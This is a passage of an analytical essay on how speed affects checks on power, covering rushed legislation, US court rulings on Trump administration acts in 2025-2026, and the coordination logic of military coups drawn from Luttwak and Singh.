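El Salvador's Assembly acted fastest. Until 2025, one Assembly had to approve a constitutional amendment and the next, after an election, had to ratify it. Bukele's allies used that procedure to abolish the requirement. On 31 July 2025 the Assembly voted 57 to 3 to remove presidential term limits, lengthen the term from five years to six and end second-round elections. Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador's Democracy Is Dying* (2025) reports that members approved the changes at 8 p.m. and ratified them in a separate session two hours later.

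In all three countries the majority existed before the bills were rushed, and a majority that can win a vote by 57 to 3 does not need speed to do so. Haste left the opposition, journalists, specialists and foreign bodies little time to read the bill and warn the public. Boyd's theory fits this effect reasonably well, since an opposition member who receives a long text an hour before the vote must respond before he has had time to understand the situation. Haste mainly affects people who would have lost the vote anyway but might have made it more politically damaging for the majority or persuaded a few waverers. A high number of fast-tracked bills does not prove a power grab, because Rogers finds fast-tracking on the rise in healthy democracies too.

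Even when a parliament acts quickly, another body can block it. In July 2017 a bill to replace most of the Supreme Court's judges passed both chambers of Poland's parliament about ten days after it was introduced. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the governing Law and Justice party, vetoed it amid large protests, then signed a revised version in December. After the party lost power in 2023, the president's independence from parliament helped protect its changes to the courts. In 2024 Duda declined to sign the new government's main bills to repair the courts and sent them to the Constitutional Tribunal, where the party's appointees sat. A rushed law has to be approved only once, and then it stays in force unless somebody can assemble the votes and signatures to repeal it.

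Rogers does not recommend abolishing fast procedures, because legislatures need them for real emergencies. One safeguard is to bar their use for bills on elections, courts, basic rights and other institutions that democratic competition depends on, or to guarantee a minimum time for studying such bills. Another is to prevent the government from deciding alone what counts as urgent, for example by giving the opposition seats on the committee that decides.

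Fast procedures can also shorten steps without skipping them. In Singapore a council normally has 30 days to check whether a bill discriminates against a racial or religious minority. If the prime minister certifies the bill as urgent, Parliament can pass it before the council reports. In Colombia urgent bills go through every stage, but on a shorter timetable, ahead of other business and with committees from the two houses sitting together. These safeguards help most against a government with an ordinary majority. Requiring a two-thirds vote to change the rules would not have restrained Fidesz, which had a two-thirds majority.

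### A division of time

The political theorist William Scheuerman has argued that the separation of powers is partly a division of time. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), he explained how classical liberal thinkers linked each branch to a different period. Legislatures make general rules for the future, so they have time to deliberate. Courts judge what people did in the past. The executive deals with the present and must be able to act at once. In *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024), Scheuerman examines how the faster pace of social life disturbs this "clockwork". If conditions change faster than legislators can write rules, the rules go out of date sooner and the executive makes more of the decisions. Power can therefore shift towards a president who has not tried to seize it.

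This account does not fit the premise that every check runs the same cycle as its opponent, only more slowly. A court that judges an act after the fact is working as intended, and a legislature that spends a year on a law may be as well.

Writers disagree about whether the slowness is still worth having. The American founders valued it. James Wilson told Pennsylvania's ratifying convention in 1787, "This system will not hurry us into war." Alexander Hamilton wanted speed and energy in the executive, but thought that disagreement in a legislature encouraged careful decisions and restrained the majority. *The Executive Unbound* (2010), by the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, argues that legislatures and courts inevitably lag behind a modern executive in a crisis, and that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than the separation of powers does.

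A commentary in IPS Journal accepts Scheuerman's view that liberal democracy has depended on slow deliberation, and criticises Europe's leaders for using one crisis after another to govern by decree. It still concludes that democracies must adapt to speed or die, and calls on them to separate decisions that need slow thought from those that do not. Enow's Oxford student essay, *The 30-Day problem*, starts with a Pentagon order of January 2026 to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It argues that slow scrutiny can expose risks that a rushed government misses, and suggests that elected representatives set broad limits in advance and let experts decide quickly within them.

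Much of this disagreement depends on what people assume happens when the legislature does nothing. Hamilton's argument is strongest where a leader needs the legislature's consent, since every extra stage gives opponents another chance to stop him, while Posner and Vermeule's applies best where he can act first and the legislature must assemble a majority to reverse him. Deciding in advance, as Enow suggests, can combine slow thought with a quick response. A rule that ends an emergency after 48 hours takes effect without a meeting, however long legislators took to agree on it. But legislators have to foresee the danger and be willing to write the rule. Experts had discussed pocket rescissions for decades before 2025, and Congress had never closed the gap in the 1974 Act.

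## Courts: late rulings that can still undo what was done

Courts are slower than most other checks. A judge cannot act until somebody sues, has to hear both sides, and may see the ruling delayed for months by an appeal. Tanks at a ford may have moved on before the other side responds, but an executive order is usually still in force when a judge reaches it. The judge can end the order and often cancel what officials did under it, so the argument that speed wins depends on how much a late ruling cannot undo.

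The many court cases in the United States over Donald Trump's acts in 2025 and 2026 show how much judges can reverse after a government has moved fast. Critics call some of these acts illegal grabs for power. His administration calls them lawful uses of the authority that voters gave him, and courts have sided with it in several cases, so none of these disputes is an agreed example of a seizure of power.

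### How a ruling reaches back

When officials act without legal power, a court can declare the act void, which means it never had any legal effect. In *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), the US Supreme Court called an unconstitutional law "as inoperative as though it had never been passed".

In 2019 the UK Supreme Court treated a suspension of Parliament as if it had never happened. Boris Johnson's government had suspended Parliament for five weeks on 10 September, shortly before Britain was due to leave the European Union. On 24 September the court held the suspension void, and members returned the next day to a session that in law had never ended. Bills that had lapsed were revived, and one act that had received royal assent at the closing ceremony had to receive it again. But the ruling could not restore the two weeks of sittings that Parliament had missed.

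When a court declares an act void, people's legal positions change, but reversing the act's practical effects usually takes a further order, such as one to repay money or reinstate someone who lost a job.

Money is the easiest thing to return, and the tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, is the largest recent example. In February 2025 Trump began imposing tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president regulate foreign trade in an emergency. On 2 April he extended them to most of the world. The federal trade court ruled against the tariffs on 28 May, and the next day a judge in Washington sided with Learning Resources, an educational toy company. Both rulings were on hold during the appeals, so importers kept paying. On 20 February 2026, more than a year after the first tariffs, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the law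 does not authorise them.

The Court gave no instructions about refunds, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh predicted in his dissent that returning the money would be a "mess". On 4 March a trade court judge ordered the customs service to recalculate the bills without the illegal duties. The service put the total at about $166 billion, from more than 330,000 importers, and in April it opened an online system for claims. The importers had lost the use of their money during the year's delay, but they kept the right to get it back. The government had earlier told the trade court that importers needed no emergency protection because it could repay them later.

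The refunds did not undo all the effects of the tariffs. Customs repays the firm that imported the goods, so a shopper who paid a higher price gets nothing unless the firm passes the money on. A refund also cannot reopen a business that closed in the meantime. On the day of the ruling, Trump replaced part of the tariffs under a narrower law, which allows a temporary duty for 150 days unless Congress extends it.

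Courts find it harder to restore jobs. In February 2025 federal agencies dismissed about 25,000 probationary employees, most of them in their first year or two in a post. On 13 March two judges ordered agencies to take thousands of them back, and the agencies began to do so, although they put many on paid leave. Higher courts suspended both orders in April. In September one of the judges, William Alsup, ruled in his final decision that the government's personnel office had directed the firings unlawfully. He did not order the agencies to rehire anyone, because many of the workers had found other jobs, the agencies had changed, and he expected the Supreme Court to block such an order. He did order them to correct records that had blamed the workers' performance.

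### Interim relief

Interim relief is a court order that freezes a situation until the judge decides the case. In American federal courts, a temporary restraining order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period. A preliminary injunction can last until the final judgment. To get an injunction, the person suing must show that they will probably win and will probably suffer irreparable harm without it. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest.

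The irreparable harm requirement leads judges to focus on lock-in. Suppose an agency starts to close, and after 60 days it has lost too many staff to be rebuilt in practice. A final ruling after 400 days would come far too late on its own, but a restraining order on day 5 would keep the staff in place, so the wait would do little damage. The court has to issue an effective order before lock-in. It does not have to respond before the government's next move, as a pilot or a tank commander would. Further moves matter only if they cause saturation, meaning there are too many for lawyers and judges to get to the urgent ones.

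Courts often issued their first rulings within days. On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop recognising the citizenship of children born in the United States to parents who were there illegally or temporarily. A judge in Seattle blocked the order on 23 January. The Supreme Court rejected it in June 2026, seventeen months after Trump signed it. The order had never taken effect. In October 2025 Trump called up the National Guard for use in Illinois over the governor's objection. A judge stopped the deployment five days later, and in December the Supreme Court refused to lift the block while the case continued.

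Judges moved even faster over Trump's building projects in Washington. On the night of 5 November 2026, Judge Tanya Chutkan stopped work on a 250-foot arch hours after two federal bodies gave it final approval. *Judges have put Trump's arch and golf course on hold* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that her order covered excavation, road closures and utility work as well as the arch itself, and that she later extended it to 3 December.

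Judge Ana Reyes stepped in to protect East Potomac Park, a public golf course that Trump wants to turn into a championship venue, only after crews had cut down 430 trees. They did so with less than a day's notice, according to NPR's *A judge halted D.C. golf course renovations* (2026). Reyes had repeatedly declined to intervene and had only warned the government against major changes. On 26 October she barred further cutting without a court order and required ten business days' written notice before the government closed any part of the park or changed it irreversibly. Her order was meant to hold things in place until the sides could argue the case.

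The notice requirement helps the court by slowing the government, and Boyd counted slowing an opponent as one way to gain tempo. A judge who learns of a closure ten working days in advance can rule before it happens. Trump still announced that work would start on 15 November, and Reyes had to step in again the day before to keep the park open. By then the golf course had no staff because its operator's lease had run out, so golfers were marking the holes themselves.

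Courts do not always grant a quick order. On 30 November 2026, a divided appeals court panel refused to stop construction of a border wall on land in Arizona that the Tohono O'odham Nation claims (Foretek, 2026, *DC Circ. Panel Won't Halt Border Wall On Tribal Land*). If the tribe later wins its case, the wall may already be built.

Sometimes a court order that takes months still comes in time. In April 2026 the Federal Communications Commission told eight television stations owned by ABC to apply early for renewal of their licences. ABC sued in August, and a judge blocked the review in late November after finding that the commission was probably punishing the network for its programmes, according to Hindustan Times' *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC station licenses*. The stations still had their licences, so the court could stop the main threat even after seven months. But the judge also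 found that the pressure on ABC's speech was a harm in itself, and a later ruling cannot bring back any programme that was dropped out of fear.

### *Trump v. CASA*

In the birthright case, the first judges issued orders protecting every affected child in the country, including those whose parents had not sued. Lawyers call such orders universal injunctions. On 27 June 2025, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that federal judges probably have no power to issue them. A judge may give complete relief to the people who sue but generally may not protect anyone else. The Court did not decide whether the birthright order was lawful.

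The ruling left other ways to protect large numbers of people. One person can sue for a whole class in the same position, states can sue for their own losses, and courts may still be able to set aside an agency's rule for everyone. But a class action adds a step, because the judge must first find that the members' claims are similar enough to decide together. The Court had delayed the birthright order for 30 days, and on 10 July, only 13 days after the ruling, a judge in New Hampshire provisionally certified a class of children and protected all of them.

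Trump's next attempt lasted longer. On 6 August 2026, about two months after losing, he signed a narrower order covering groups such as children of parents the government calls alien enemies, and children born through commercial surrogacy. El Cronista's *Trump loses another court battle over U.S. citizenship* (2026) reports that a judge blocked it for a class of children on 25 November, 111 days later. The injunction protects children in the class born since the day Trump signed the order, including those born before the ruling. *CASA* may explain some of the delay, but so may the date the families sued and the judge's timetable.

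Kuo, in *On the Dangerous Road to Instantaneous Democracy*, criticises *CASA* for weakening what he calls an "institutional decelerator". He argues that the public may rush to support a harsh measure, then reject it after seeing what it does to families. An early injunction gives people time to see those effects, and gives the opposition time to regroup, without settling whether the policy is lawful. On this account, the slowness of courts is useful in itself, much as Scheuerman thinks it is in legislatures.

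Injunctions can also do harm, and the case for *CASA* starts there. Before the ruling, opponents of a policy could sue in several courts and needed to win in only one, while the government had to win in all of them. One judge could stop a national policy within days, before either side had gathered much evidence. Democratic and Republican administrations had both complained about this. Trump's officials add that voters chose him in 2024 to carry out his programme and did not choose the judges. An injunction that lasts seventeen months takes up more than a third of a four-year term, and the government does not get that time back even if it wins. Kuo's argument would justify slowing a lawful and popular policy as readily as an unlawful one.

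### The White House ballroom

The new White House ballroom is the clearest example of building faster than a court could rule. The government began demolishing the East Wing in October 2025 and finished in December, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026). The National Trust, a preservation charity chartered by Congress, sued on 12 December (Berg, *White House Ballroom Suit Will Continue, Preservationists Say*, 2026). No judge ruled on the demolition in time to affect it.

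The construction that followed took longer, which gave the Trust a better chance of stopping it. Law360's *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service* (2026) records that the judge refused the Trust's first request on 26 February 2026. At a hearing on 17 March he criticised the government for changing its account of which law allowed the project, and promised to try to rule before work above ground began. On 31 March, 109 days after the Trust sued, he ordered most of that work to stop.

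The order never had much effect on the site. Courts can grant interim relief against an injunction as well as against a government, and successive pauses kept the builders working:

- The judge suspended his own order for a short time to allow an appeal.
- The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended it from 17 April while it considered the case.
- On 7 August the D.C. Circuit upheld the injunction but left it on hold for another two weeks.
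- On 21 August Chief Justice John Roberts suspended it again.
- On 31 August the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let construction continue for as long as the case remained before it.

Solicitor General John Sauer, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, told the justices that 250 people were working on the project 20 hours a day, seven days a week. He described it as past the point of no return, according to *Trump's 'lightning speed' outpaces the courts*, a New York Times report published in the Philadelphia Inquirer in September 2026.

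The majority held that the Trust probably lacked standing, the direct personal stake needed to sue in federal court. It did not rule that the Trust had come too late. The Trust had relied on one member, the architectural historian Alison Hoagland, who often walks past the White House and said the ballroom would spoil the view. The majority treated this as distaste for a government decision, which anyone might feel. Roberts answered in his dissent that the Court had accepted a wish to look at a crocodile as a sufficient interest. He thought the construction was probably unlawful because Congress had not approved it. The majority expressly left that question open.

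A faster court that took the same view of standing would have reached the same result in October 2025. But building quickly helped the government with the other part of the test, which compares the harm to each side. Sauer warned of an unstable, unfinished structure 70 feet high, and the majority accepted that a halt could cause construction problems, so each week of building made stopping look more dangerous. The majority also relied on security officials' sworn statements that the ballroom would shield a military installation underneath, an argument that did not depend on how much had been built.

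*Reply in Support of Application for Stay* (Sauer, 2026) denies that the government tried to outrun the judges. It attributes the hurry to threats to the president's life and calls the injunction "judicial overreach", a phrase from a dissenting appeals judge. Sauer also argued that, to the extent that Hoagland objected to losing the old East Wing, no order about the future could help her because the building was gone.

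In June, Judge Patricia Millett asked a government lawyer whether courts would be powerless if the government quickly bulldozed the Statue of Liberty, and he answered, "I think that's right, yes." In a later brief, Sauer argued instead that plenty of people could sue over the statue, such as the owner of a boat service to the site. Dorf on Law's *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (2026) argues that the decision makes it extremely hard for people with an aesthetic interest to sue. Someone whose business was at stake could still sue, but only if such a person existed and acted in time.

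Buehler (2026) reports in *Trump Asks High Court To Make Ballroom Decision Permanent* that the government asked the Court in November to make its temporary order permanent. A later president or Congress could in principle demolish the ballroom or give it another use, but nobody can bring back the original East Wing, and few politicians may want to pay for a replica.

Orders on citizenship, trade or troops affect the balance of power much more than a costly ballroom, which gives a president no new authority. Courts can later take away the orders' legal force. An agency that supervises or restrains the executive is a harder case, because its power depends on both its legal duties and the people who carry them out.

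### Agencies without staff

Congress created the US Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent corporation to prevent and end conflicts abroad. On 14 March 2025 the administration dismissed most of its board and installed a new acting president, and on 17 March officials entered the building with police. Judge Beryl Howell refused to issue an emergency order two days later. Most of the staff then lost their jobs, and the new leadership transferred the building to the government.

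On 19 May, about two months after officials entered the building, Howell issued a final ruling that the takeover was unlawful and that everything done under it was void, including the dismissals and the transfer. Staff returned to the building that week. Though late, the ruling reversed almost everything, but it lasted only 39 days. On 27 June the D.C. Circuit suspended it because it thought the president probably did have the power to remove the board. The staff lost their jobs again in July, and in December the State Department put Trump's name on the institute. Howell had ruled soon enough to restore the institute, but a disagreement among judges about presidential power decided the outcome.

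The closure of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which managed most American foreign aid, went further before any court could stop it. Trump froze foreign aid on his first day, and by early February the agency had closed its headquarters. On 7 February a judge stopped it from putting about 2,200 employees on leave, but lifted the order two weeks later. On 13 February another judge ordered the government to resume payments. The Supreme Court refused on 5 March to block an order to pay contractors and charities almost $2 billion for work they had already done. Five days later the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that he had cancelled 83 per cent of the agency's programmes.

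On 18 March a third judge found that the way officials had dismantled USAID was probably unconstitutional, but an appeals court suspended his order ten days later. The agency stopped running aid programmes on 1 July, and that month Congress cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid. Courts could make the government pay old bills because the debts still existed. But reviving a clinic that had dismissed its nurses would have taken new staff, new supplies and patients who trusted it to stay open, and those patients could not recover the months of treatment they had missed.

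The same difference appears in the case of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. On 14 March 2025 Trump ordered cuts to the agency that runs it. In late April a judge ordered the government to restore staff, programming, and grants to related broadcasters. *The D.C. Circuit Has Quietly Set the Rules for Dismantling Government* (Anderson 2025) describes the appeal. On 1 May a panel of the D.C. Circuit suspended the orders on staff and grants. The full court revived the order on grants, because without monthly payments the broadcasters would be "unable to exist except as a formal matter". It left the order on staff suspended, and in the meantime the administration dismissed 600 contractors.

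Officials at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects bank customers and borrowers, used a similar opening. An appeals panel allowed them to dismiss employees they had individually judged unnecessary, and within days they sent termination notices to the vast majority of the staff. The trial judge suspended the notices while she checked whether anyone had made those judgements, and the panel then withdrew its permission.

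Much of the difficulty comes from where employees and grant recipients must bring their complaints. The government argues that federal workers must go to specialised bodies such as the Merit Systems Protection Board, and that those who lose grants must go to the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly awards money. As Anderson explains, neither route readily offers interim relief. A worker may win back pay years later, after the agency has effectively stopped functioning.

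Schmidt and Metzger, in *Some Realism About Constitutional Remedies*, argue that limiting courts to awarding compensation suits an executive that obeys the law only when a court forces it to. They borrow the idea of the "bad man" from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, meaning someone who treats law purely as a prediction of what courts will do. Such an executive could achieve all its aims even after courts rule against it, because the compensation comes out of public funds and the agency or programme stays closed. They do not want an injunction in every case, but they want judges to be able to order one.

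### Court orders and compliance

Even a prompt injunction fails if officials ignore it. *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis*, by Baude, Bray and Levy, cites a Washington Post count from July 2025. The administration had by then lost 165 lawsuits, and in 57 of them it was accused of defying or frustrating the courts. These were only accusations, and some depended on what an order meant. Baude and colleagues nevertheless think they are broadly right, and call the Justice Department's claim that the administration had always complied a gross overstatement.

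Judges have few ways to force a senior official to obey. Criminal contempt normally requires a government prosecutor, and the president can pardon anyone convicted. A pardon can't block civil contempt, which pressures someone until they comply, but civil contempt can start a confrontation in which higher courts back down. Baude and colleagues cite several cases in which that happened.

Presidents have still obeyed many rulings they hated. Harry Truman gave back the steel mills he had seized in 1952, and Richard Nixon handed over the recordings that ended his presidency. In March 2025 the Trump administration deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador by mistake. Officials repeatedly insisted that he would not return, even after the Supreme Court upheld an order to facilitate his release. In June, after he had spent almost three months in custody abroad, they brought him back to face criminal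 charges, so the order worked, though late and incompletely.

### Two accounts of 2026

The Inquirer's report opens by claiming that the courts "cannot keep up" with Trump. Besides the ballroom, it cites immigration, spending, mass firings and the restructuring of agencies. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, says that if officials cut off money an organisation depends on, even a temporary loss may discourage it from suing. This method does not require officials to finish before a judge rules. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting in a case about postal voting, wrote of a "Catch-Me-If-You-Can approach".

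A few months earlier, MS NOW had described the flood of executive orders as a trickle. It relied on New York Times reporting about Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, who had warned colleagues that aggressive moves might backfire. In October 2025, when Trump was threatening to use the Insurrection Act to send troops to Illinois, Scharf wrote that the resulting litigation might cancel out any flexibility the president gained. His memos suggest that slow courts can affect a decision before anyone sues, because officials expect to lose later, but they do not show how often Trump took the advice.

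The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The ballroom and the emptied agencies support the claim that courts were too slow, while the tariffs and the birthright order needed continuing legal authority and lost it. Both accounts are overstated. The ballroom continued because of a ruling on standing as well as delay, and the blitz had not stopped for good, since Trump signed his new birthright order in August and pressed ahead with the arch that autumn.

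Davis Ingle, a White House spokesman, told the Times that the president was moving at "lightning speed" because there was no time to waste in carrying out his mission. Samuel Bray, who co-wrote *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis*, defended the limits on judges. He argued that people obey courts even in bitter disputes partly because judges stay within their role, which includes waiting for a plaintiff with a real stake. If he is right, fewer people might obey a court that dropped its rules to keep pace with a president.

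Delay helped Trump most clearly when he was a defendant. In August 2023 the special counsel Jack Smith charged him with trying to overturn the 2020 election, and Smith wanted a trial before the November 2024 election. Trump claimed immunity, and Sauer, then his personal lawyer, urged the Supreme Court not to decide at "breakneck speed". In December 2023 the Court rejected Smith's request for an early ruling. In July 2024 it ruled that Trump had broad but not unlimited immunity, too late for a trial before the vote. Trump won, and the Justice Department dropped the case. The Inquirer quotes a law professor who says that Trump had outrun the prosecutors, but he did so by slowing the case. This worked because the election date was fixed and winning would give him control of the prosecution.

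### How far rulings reversed each act

The table is ordered roughly from the most complete reversal to the least. For cases still open, the last column describes their effects so far.

| Act | When the government acted | First order against it | Main later ruling | How far the courts reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First birthright citizenship order | 20 January 2025 | 23 January 2025 | Supreme Court rejected it, June 2026 | Fully; it never took effect |
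| National Guard deployment in Illinois | 4 October 2025 | 9 October 2025 | Supreme Court left the block in place, 23 December 2025 | Almost fully |
| Emergency tariffs | February to April 2025 | 28 May 2025, then on hold | Supreme Court struck them down, 20 February 2026 | Largely; importers can reclaim the duties, but shoppers have no claim on customs |
| Deportation of Kilmar Abrego Garcia | 15 March 2025 | 4 April 2025 | Supreme Court upheld the order in the main, 10 April 2025 | Partly; he returned in June after months in custody |
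| Cuts at Voice of America and related broadcasters | 14 March 2025 | Late April 2025 | Full appeals court revived the order on grants, 28 May 2025 | Partly; grants resumed, but 600 contractors had lost their jobs |
| Takeover of the US Institute of Peace | 14–17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025, declared void | Appeals court suspended the ruling, 27 June 2025 | Almost fully for 39 days, then not at all |
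| Dismissal of probationary employees | February 2025 | 13 March 2025 | Judge found the firings unlawful, September 2025 | Slightly; agencies corrected records but did not have to rehire |
| Closure of USAID | January to July 2025 | 7 February 2025 | Supreme Court let an order to pay for past work stand, 5 March 2025 | Slightly; old bills paid, programmes and agency not restored |
| White House ballroom | Construction from early 2026 | 31 March 2026, then on hold | Supreme Court let work continue, 31 August 2026 | Not at all so far |
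| Demolition of the East Wing | October to December 2025 | None | None | Not at all; nobody can restore the original |

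## Soldiers, officials and publics: speed as a way to shape expectations

Checks on power depend on people who carry out orders, and so do the leaders who try to get past those checks. A court can declare the takeover of an agency void, but staff get their offices back only if the people occupying the building leave. Similarly, a martial law decree closes a parliament only if soldiers keep the members out.

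This dependence is the strongest argument for speed in politics. People who plan coups have always hurried, and the record suggests they are right to. They hurry to convince soldiers and officials that the matter is settled. This reason has little to do with Boyd's, since the tactic can work even on an officer who understands events perfectly well.

### Most of the state only has to wait

In 1968 the military strategist Edward Luttwak published *Coup d'État*, the best-known account of how coups work, written as a manual for plotters. In the preface to the revised edition, Luttwak (2016) calls a coup a form of politics that uses guns as "an aid to persuasion". He adds that coups rarely succeed if the plotters do much shooting.

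A government has an army, police and security services to defend it, and usually some parties, unions or religious groups that prefer it to the alternatives. A few hundred plotters could not defeat all of these, but Luttwak explains in the chapter *The Strategy of the Coup d'État* that they do not have to. Before the coup they win over some units and make sure that the rest of the armed forces cannot or will not intervene. On the day itself they need the political groups to stay passive only for a short time. The visible part of the coup, in which they seize a few buildings and arrest some ministers, works only because of this largely hidden preparation.

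Luttwak says plotters should move as fast as possible between coming into the open and controlling the state. During this phase, some people stay neutral while they wait to see who wins. Some forces would fight for the government but need hours to assemble and travel. As long as nobody knows what the plotters stand for, each party can hope they are on its side. If the coup stalls, the plotters acquire what Luttwak calls a political coloration, and everyone who dislikes it has a reason to unite against them.

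Only the forces still assembling resemble the defender in the river example, whose reserve reached the ford too late. An officer waiting to see who wins may have tanks, fuel and a clear view of events. He can still act, so he is not paralysed in Boyd's sense, but his inaction helps the plotters just as much.

The quick phase also depends on slow recruitment beforehand. Striking many places almost at once takes many trained and armed people, and Luttwak thinks plotters can usually find them only in the state's own forces. If each approach to a potential recruit has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the plot, a plot that needs 50 recruits stays secret about 36 per cent of the time, and one that needs 100 about 13 per cent.

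Rulers can exploit this. Luttwak describes governments that spy on their own officers, keep several armed forces under separate commands and discourage them from talking to one another. South Korea did the reverse in 1977, when it merged three military security organisations under American pressure to improve coordination against the North. Two years later, after President Park Chung-hee's assassination, Chun Doo-hwan, the general in charge of the merged command, used it to arrest the army's chief of staff and take power. Luttwak believes Chun could not have done so against three competing organisations.

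### Joining the winning side

Luttwak explains why plotters need bystanders. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh asks what makes a bystander choose a side. The book draws on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. Most of its case studies come from Ghana, where Singh examined seven attempts between 1967 and 1981.

Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They looked for the likely winner, out of self-interest and because they felt responsible for their soldiers. Singh therefore rejected the common idea that a coup is a kind of election among officers, won by the more popular side. He also rejected the idea that it is a battle, won by the stronger or more skilful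 side. Both sides want to rule the country afterwards, so they avoid heavy fighting, and the losers usually flee or surrender.

Singh therefore treated a coup as a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes a definition of such a game as one in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Each officer's choice depends on what he expects the other officers to do, and theirs depend on what they expect of him. The same army will give a coup the support it needs if everyone expects it to succeed, and none if everyone expects it to fail.

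A simple version gives joining the winners a value of 1, joining the losers a value of −3, since a failed plotter may face prison or a firing squad, and staying out a value of 0. If *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, the expected value of joining is

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3.

This is above zero only when *p* is more than 0.75, so an officer joins only if he thinks the coup is more than 75 per cent likely to succeed. Suppose opposing the coup has matching values, 1 if it fails and −3 if it succeeds. He then opposes it only if he thinks it is less than 25 per cent likely to succeed.

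| Choice | If the coup succeeds | If the coup fails | Best choice when he thinks success is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | 1 | −3 | More than 75 per cent likely |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | Between 25 and 75 per cent likely |
| Oppose | −3 | 1 | Less than 25 per cent likely |

Luttwak's neutral officers fall in the wide middle band. If plotters need officers only to stay neutral, they can succeed even when most officers think the odds are poor, provided those officers do not think them hopeless. Plotters who need more help can also frighten neutral officers into joining. If an officer who stayed neutral would lose 1 after a successful coup, perhaps because the new rulers would dismiss him, he joins once he puts the coup's chances above 60 per cent.

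### A broadcast and a refusal

Plotters raise an officer's estimate of their chances by showing early that they are in control, and for decades they did this by seizing the radio station. Singh argued that the content of the broadcast was crucial, and that plotters should spend little time on their grievances and insist that they have already won and that everyone important has joined them. If enough officers believe this, it becomes true. Singh called the technique "making a fact".

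Imagine 200 coup attempts, of which 100 succeed and 100 fail. An officer who knows nothing else puts the chance of success at 50 per cent and stays out. Suppose the plotters hold the radio station at dawn in 90 of the successful attempts but in 20 of the failures. When he hears them on the air, he knows this is one of those 110 attempts, 90 of which succeed. His estimate rises to 82 per cent, and he joins.

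Suppose that a respected commander publicly refuses to take part. If this happens in 30 per cent of successful coups and 80 per cent of failed ones, it would occur in 27 of the 90 successes and 16 of the 20 failures. The officer's estimate of success falls to 27 in 43, or 63 per cent, which is too low for him to join. Two more such refusals would lower it to 19 per cent, and he would then actively oppose the coup. In practice, the later refusals would probably count for less, because officers copy one another.

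The same two pieces of news can lead an officer to join a coup or stay out, depending on which he hears first. If he hears of the refusal first, his confidence that the coup will succeed falls from 50 to 27 per cent. The broadcast then raises it to 63 per cent, but he still stays out. If he hears the broadcast first, his confidence rises to 82 per cent and he joins. By the time he learns of the refusal, he has committed himself and needs the coup to succeed. Plotters therefore have good reason to show control before anybody refuses, and a single early refusal can do more than many late ones.

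This effect of speed is momentum, not tempo, because it works even when nobody is slow or confused. Confusion may even limit the plotters. An officer who cannot tell what is going on keeps his estimate of the coup's chances near 50 per cent, which gives the plotters his neutrality but not his help. To get his help, they must give him a clear picture, even if it is false. Boyd's advice to multiply uncertainty and doubt therefore suits only the aim of keeping him neutral.

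By Singh's account, the plotters in Moscow in August 1991 had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the army, the public and finally the plotters that the coup was failing.

### The evidence from rank

Singh found that coups led by higher-ranking officers are more likely to succeed. A general can call a meeting, speak for the army and persuade colleagues that the decision is already made, while a captain with the same number of tanks has to prove that others support him.

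Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, give Singh's totals as 238 successes in 471 attempts, or about 51 per cent, with 197 of the attempts led from the middle or lower ranks. Their own data cover 477 attempts by military officers from 1950 to 2017. They counted a coup as successful if the plotters held power for ten days, and sorted plotters by whether they already belonged to the political elite, which usually but not always matches rank. Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led coups in Egypt in 1952 and 1954. The first counts as an outsider coup and the second as an insider coup, because by 1954 he sat on the ruling council.

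| Leaders of the coup | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers in the political elite | 191 | 146 | 76.4 per cent |
| Other officers | 286 | 83 | 29 per cent |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48 per cent |

The gap is large, but it does not prove that expectations caused it. Sutton (2016), in a review also called *Seizing Power*, points out that senior officers may command more force. Singh has a partial answer, because he defined the middle ranks as the officers in charge of fighting units. If military force decided coups, those officers should do at least as well as generals in desk jobs. But generals can normally give colonels orders, so the data cannot fully separate a general's authority from his reputation as a likely winner.

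Plotters also choose when to act. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that they move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of being executed. If so, the success rate reflects how much risk plotters accept more than how vulnerable governments are. The 76.4 per cent would then not measure what an average group of senior officers could achieve, because it leaves out those who judged the odds too poor and did not act.

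Other objections concern what officers care about. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz discusses a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that Singh thought nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled the messages. It failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which looks to her more like loyalty than coordination. She also suspects that a regime's unpopularity may be what makes a message believable. The historian Orbach argues that ideology and civilians matter more than Singh allowed. His examples are the plot of July 1944, which collapsed when German officers learned that Hitler was alive, and the Tokyo mutiny of 1936, which failed once the emperor ordered its suppression.

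The game can accommodate some of this. An officer who loathes the plotters so much that winning with them is worth nothing to him will not join, however likely he thinks they are to succeed. He may still stay out of the fight if he thinks resistance is hopeless. Ideology then determines which officers are open to persuasion, and those officers act on what they expect to happen. Singh's claim that beliefs hardly matter is too strong for an army with a deep shared loyalty, but it may fairly describe the officers he interviewed in Ghana.

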